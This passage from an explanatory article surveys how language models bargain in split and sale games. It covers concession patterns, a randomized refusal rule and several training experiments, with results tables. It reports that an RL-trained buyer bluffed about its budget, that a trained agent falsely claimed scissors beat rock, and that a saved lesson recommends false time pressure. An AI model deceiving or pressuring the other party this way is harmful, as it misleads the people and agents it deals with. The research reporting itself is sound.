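Claude Opus 4.8's greedy proposer, which came down to half only in the fifth round, fits this explanation well. Many other concessions don't, because the opponent hadn't applied any pressure. GPT-4 bid above the seller's price in some sales, and Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI almost the whole sum before the other AI had a chance to refuse. The SidConArena agent sold its scarce token to the first bidder while others were waiting.

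### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations overlap. Training on human feedback could have created the internal features, and an even split could be both a meeting point and a recited answer. The table lists findings that fit each explanation and an experiment that would help distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | Findings it accounts for | Experiment to separate it |
|---|---|---|
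| Half is a meeting point | Equal requests became rarer when agents could see each other's projects | Compare the same model in the demand game and the dictator game, since only the demand game requires coordination |
| Training rewards agreeableness | GPT-4o proposed generous trades, and an agent with a scarce token took the first offer | Run the same games on one model before and after training on human feedback |
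| The model recites a textbook answer | GPT-4 accepted almost anything in the standard ultimatum game but not in the three-turn version | Disguise a famous game without changing its payoffs, then keep the famous wording and change a rule |
| The model doesn't use what it knows | Informed car sellers did no better, and a seller settled for $65 despite knowing about a $100 budget | Reveal the opponent's exact limit, ask the model for the best possible demand, and check whether it makes that demand |
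| Internal features produce generosity | One steering vector changed gifts, ultimatum offers and minimum acceptable offers | Steer the features while an opponent holds a hardball demand, and measure the model's concessions |
| Conceding is the correct reply | A greedy proposer came down to half only in the last round | Mix opponents who never move with others who back down at a known rate, and compare the timing of the model's concessions with the best possible timing |

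## Can a model be made to hold its position without losing deals?

An agent that accepts any split gives its opponents a reason to demand more. Refusing everything below half removes that reason, but the agent then earns nothing from opponents who never back down. An agent can avoid both extremes by refusing unfair demands only some of the time.

### Refusing at random

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, described such a rule in 2013 on the discussion site LessWrong. In a $100 game, the player always accepts an even split. If the opponent demands d dollars, and d is more than 50, the player accepts with a probability slightly under 50/d, so the opponent earns slightly less than $50 on average.

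| Demand | 50/d | Player accepts | Opponent's average | Player's average | Lost to failed talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 100% | 100% | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| $70 | 71.4% | 70% | $49 | $21 | $30 |
| $80 | 62.5% | 60% | $48 | $12 | $40 |

The rule costs both sides money, but it costs the opponent more. A player who always accepted a demand for $70 would earn $30 a game. Refusing 30% of the time costs the player an average of $9 a game and the opponent $21. If the demand is $80, refusing 40% of the time costs the player $8 and the opponent $32. A player who refused every time would earn nothing from stubborn opponents. Refusing at random keeps some of that income and still makes their demands unprofitable.

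An opponent would struggle to learn from experience that demanding $70 earns it $1 less on average than an even split. Each demand pays either $70 or nothing, so it would take thousands of games to notice the difference. The player could make the difference easier to notice by accepting only half of the time, which cuts the opponent's average to $35, but the player's own average then falls to $15. The player would lose less by announcing the rule in advance, if the opponent believes it.

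Like the threat to refuse in an ultimatum game, the announcement may not be credible. A software agent could commit itself by letting a separate program draw the random number and enforce the result. The program would also help because most of the models Araujo and Uhlig tested gave nearly the same answer every time.

The rule also needs adjusting for negotiations with several rounds. If the opponent can demand $70 in up to five rounds, and the player has a 70% chance of accepting each time, the demand succeeds in 99.8% of games. To keep the overall chance at 70%, the player's chance of accepting in each round should be only about 21%.

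### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Suppose A believes that it deserves $60, perhaps because it found the deal, and B believes in an even split. If both insist, they get nothing. Under the random rule, B accepts A's demand for $60 with a probability slightly under 50/60, or 83.3%. If B accepts 82% of the time, A averages $49.20 and B averages $32.80.

An honest disagreement of this size therefore costs the two sides less than a fifth of the money. A also gains nothing by adopting a self-serving idea of fairness, because it would have earned slightly more by asking for $50. More deals fail when the disagreement is larger. If A thought it deserved $80, B would have to refuse about two times in five.

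B can't do any of this without knowing how large the pie is, and in most sales it doesn't know. The training experiments below all let the model learn from results instead, and none of them tests Yudkowsky's rule.

### Paying a buyer for lower prices

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer in an experiment published in April. In reinforcement learning, a model plays many times and gets a score, and training makes the moves that led to higher scores more likely. The buyer was Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized Alibaba model. It bargained with another copy of the same model over 802 Amazon products, in talks of up to six rounds. Neither side knew the other's limit. After a deal, the buyer's reward was

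(budget − price) / |budget − cost|.

When a profitable deal was possible, the reward was the buyer's share of the surplus. If the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, any deal earned a negative reward. Failed talks earned zero, and bidding over budget ended the talks with a reward of −1. The researchers also stopped the seller from selling below cost.

Each training step used 512 negotiations. In the first 12 steps, the buyer learned to open much lower. Its bids then became too low, and from about step 12 to step 20 more talks ended without a deal. The buyer raised its opening bids a little and the agreement rate recovered. After step 30 it lowered them again, but this time the agreement rate stayed near 90% and the talks got longer.

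Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to better persuasion. Their results don't separate the effect of the buyer's messages from that of its bids, so the buyer may instead have learned which sequence of bids this particular seller would accept. Sending the same bids without messages would help distinguish between these explanations.

One of their examples is a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, then offered its entire budget and said so. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, and said, "I can go no higher." This was a bluff, since it had another $26 to spend, but the seller accepted, which gave the buyer 79% of the surplus.

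### Does the training hold up against tougher sellers?

The next table compares the buyer, before and after training, with GPT-5.4 set to reason at length. Each cell gives the average reward, then the agreement rate. The first row uses the seller from training, but with products the buyer hadn't seen. For the last three rows, Liu and colleagues added a persona prompt to the seller's instructions.

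| Seller | Before training | After training | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.01, 73% | 0.77, 92% | 0.40, 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.27, 61% | 0.41, 75% | 0.18, 91% |
| Begging | −0.02, 59% | 0.70, 77% | 0.38, 89% |
| Insulting | −0.16, 35% | 0.50, 73% | 0.23, 64% |
| Unyielding | −0.37, 1% | 0.12, 40% | 0.03, 7% |

Against the familiar seller, the trained buyer took 84% of the surplus in the deals it closed, up from 24%, and it closed more deals. On average, it also did better than GPT-5.4 against every seller in the table. But its tough bargaining still lost some deals. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, a quarter of the trained buyer's talks failed, compared with 9% when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer.

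The unyielding seller was told to refuse almost every offer, so it is the closest of the five to a hardball opponent. Before training, the buyer bid over its own budget in 37% of its negotiations with this seller, compared with 52% for Llama 3.3 70B. Training cut the buyer's rate to about 1%, so it did learn to hold its position at its budget limit. However, its reward and agreement rate together imply that it took about 30% of the surplus in the deals it closed, rather than holding out for half.

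The paper gives 0.408 as both the trained buyer's average reward against GPT-5.4 and its share in closed deals. Both can't be right, because a quarter of the talks failed and earned zero. If 0.408 is the average reward, the buyer's share in closed deals was about 0.54. If it is the share, the average reward was about 0.31, which is still higher than the other buyers' rewards. The main text also gives lower rewards for GPT-5.4 against the insulting and unyielding sellers than the appendix does. The table uses the appendix figures, which are less favorable to the trained buyer.

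### A second experiment with the opposite result

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, also from April 2026, reinforcement learning made models close more deals but take a smaller share. The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first imitated transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then learned by playing against GPT-4.1, sometimes as the buyer and sometimes as the seller.

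In the second stage, the model could earn a reward of up to 2.5 points. Up to 1 point came from its share of the surplus, which was zero if talks failed. The other 1.5 points were for producing valid commands and bargaining consistently, such as not accepting an offer worse than one it had already rejected.

The table shows two of the four combinations of model and role. Each cell gives the result against GPT-4.1, then against o3-mini, which was not a training opponent.

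| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's surplus share | 22%, 11% | 41%, 36% | 20%, 12% |
| 14B seller's surplus share | 39%, 33% | 51–68% | 40%, 38% |
| 14B seller's agreement rate | 97%, 95% | 49%, 41% | 99%, 96% |

(The 51–68% is the range for sellers of both sizes, across different price levels and both opponents.)

Imitation made the 14B seller tougher but reduced its earnings. Before training, it averaged about 38% of the available surplus against GPT-4.1, counting failed talks as zero. After imitation, it averaged at most 34%, because half of the talks failed. The exception was the 8B buyer, which had reached agreement in only 54% of its talks with GPT-4.1 before training. Imitation improved both its share and its agreement rate, and the gains carried over to o3-mini.

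The researchers blame the second stage's reward for the loss of toughness. Closing a deal can earn some reward for the surplus share, while walking away always earns zero, so training favors closing. This can't be the whole explanation, because failed talks also earned zero in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the buyer's share more than tripled. The experiments differ in several ways. GPT-4.1 may have been harder to win concessions from than an untrained Qwen3, most of the possible reward came from things other than price, and a penalty kept the model close to the version produced by imitation training.

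The rewards also treat bad deals differently, and the results fit this explanation better. Liu and colleagues penalized deals that lost the buyer money. In the second experiment, a losing deal earned zero for surplus, the same as walking away. When no profitable deal existed, the 8B seller originally sold at a loss 4% of the time. Imitation cut that to 0.5% or less, but reinforcement learning returned it to 4% against GPT-4.1 and raised it to 6.5% against o3-mini.

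### Do tougher negotiators always lose deals?

The same project compared five models it had not trained, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models, in 15,000 negotiations. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. o3 took 77% of the surplus and closed 96% of possible deals, the highest figures of any seller. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and got the smallest share of the surplus, 24%, and the lowest agreement rate, 86%.

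A high opening price left o3 plenty of room to come down. It conceded 55% of its remaining profit per round on average, more than any other seller, so its success came from asking for a lot and then lowering its price. With only five models, other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

The pressure also led opponents to accept deals they should have refused. When no profitable deal existed, sellers facing o3 as the buyer agreed to sell at a loss in 5% of talks, and GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5%.

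### Teaching a model to answer greed

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to how the opponent behaves. Their two splitting games do not have a fixed sum, because the players value the items differently. One game uses hats, books and balls. The other, Trust-and-Split, uses ten coins, each worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. In each of ten rounds, the players send each other messages and then claim coins. If they claim more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

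If both players claim everything, each gets five coins, for a total of 55 points. If all ten coins go to the player who values them more, the total is 100. The players do best over time by taking turns, because each is equally likely to be the one with the higher value.

In ordinary multi-agent training, each agent learns to maximize its own reward against a copy of itself. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy when trained this way. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their values but still claimed every coin. Training agents on the sum of both players' rewards made them cooperative but easy to exploit.

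The researchers' alternative, Advantage Alignment, changes how training scores each move. An "advantage" is how much better a result was than the average for the same situation. Leaving out discounting, the score for a move is

own advantage + β × (opponent's advantage) × (sum of own earlier advantages),

where β sets the strength of the second part. Suppose a generous move costs the agent 1 point and gains the opponent 3, and β is 1. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +1, the move scores −1 + 3 = 2, and training encourages it. If they add up to −1, it scores −4, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to be generous when things have gone well and to withhold generosity when they have not.

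These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split, for agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
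| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy agent does worse against an Advantage Alignment agent than another Advantage Alignment agent would, getting 30 points instead of about 42. The Advantage Alignment agent also loses few points by defending itself, since it scores almost as much as a greedy agent would in its place. However, it takes some advantage of opponents that always cooperate.

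Piche and colleagues then trained a new agent purely to beat a fixed opponent. They used a game in which rock-paper-scissors hands decide who values the coins more. The agent learned to take more than its share from GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. It learned to cooperate when the opponent was a fixed Advantage Alignment agent.

The method isn't reliable yet. In Trust-and-Split, two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo3 7B, broke down. Telling the untrained Qwen model to play tit-for-tat did not give it the same protection in either splitting game.

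The proportional rule also removes the main danger of a hardball demand. Two players who each claim all of a $100 pie would get $50 each under this rule, but nothing in a demand game. These results are therefore evidence that training can teach a model to reciprocate, but they don't show whether it could do so in a fixed-sum game without losing deals.

### Learning from notes instead of retraining

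A cheaper approach leaves the model unchanged and improves its instructions. In *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model plays 2,000 games against a copy of itself, using eight different prompts. After each batch of games, it reviews some of them and writes down lessons. It merges similar lessons, deletes contradictory ones, and uses the rest to improve later prompts.

One test was a classroom exercise in which two players divide $2.00. Each player may have private instructions that limit what it can accept or encourage a certain bargaining style. The opponents were three models that had not been used in the preparation.

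GPT-4o-mini won 32% of its games with the standard prompt and 52% with the improved one. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 17% to 48%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it only to 30%. The saved lessons made the most difference, as GPT-4o-mini won 25% of its games when prompts were selected by tournament alone and 49% when the lessons were added. Its win rate ranged from 46% to 63% between attempts.

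Xie and colleagues report wins, but not the share of the money or the agreement rate. Winning more often does not necessarily mean earning more. GPT-4's cunning persona also won most of its games that had a winner, but its average payoff barely changed. The only lesson Xie and colleagues print from this game advises the player to pressure its opponent by presenting its offer as a time-sensitive opportunity. It does not cover refusing a poor split.

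### Redirecting threats

Surrogate goals address a different loss, the damage done when an opponent carries out a threat. Suppose an opponent demands $80 out of $100 and threatens to do $40 of damage to the other side's property if refused. The property's owner could instruct its agent to treat the destruction of a worthless token as just as bad as that damage. If threatening the token is easier and works just as well, the opponent has a reason to threaten the token instead. If the agent then refuses and the opponent destroys the token, the owner loses nothing of value.

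The agent has to respond to threats against the token in the same way as threats against the property. If it gives in more readily to protect the token, it invites extra threats, but if it gives in less readily, the opponent will go back to threatening the property.

Surrogate goals would reduce the harm when the agent refuses, but they wouldn't improve the split when it gives in. They also can't protect against an opponent who only threatens to walk away, because that threat is against the deal itself, and the owner really does want its share of the $100.

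### Holding out for half, or learning to play hardball?

The largest gains on a single price came from teaching the model to play hardball. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer with a reward that rose with its share of the surplus, up to all of it, and gave no special weight to an even split. The buyer learned to open very low, bluff about its budget and take whatever each seller would give up. It got most of the surplus from a weak seller and less than a third from a stubborn one.

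The seller in that experiment did not learn from its losses. If both sides were trained this way, each might learn to demand most of the surplus, and more talks would fail. In Piche and colleagues' games, ordinary training led both sides to play greedily, although the splitting rule prevented deadlock.

A reward could instead stop rising once the agent gets half, so that asking for 80% would add risk without benefit. This reward alone wouldn't teach the agent to refuse a bad split, because 20% still earns more than nothing if the opponent never concedes. The agent would also have to train against some opponents who demand less after a refusal, either later in the same negotiation or the next time they meet.
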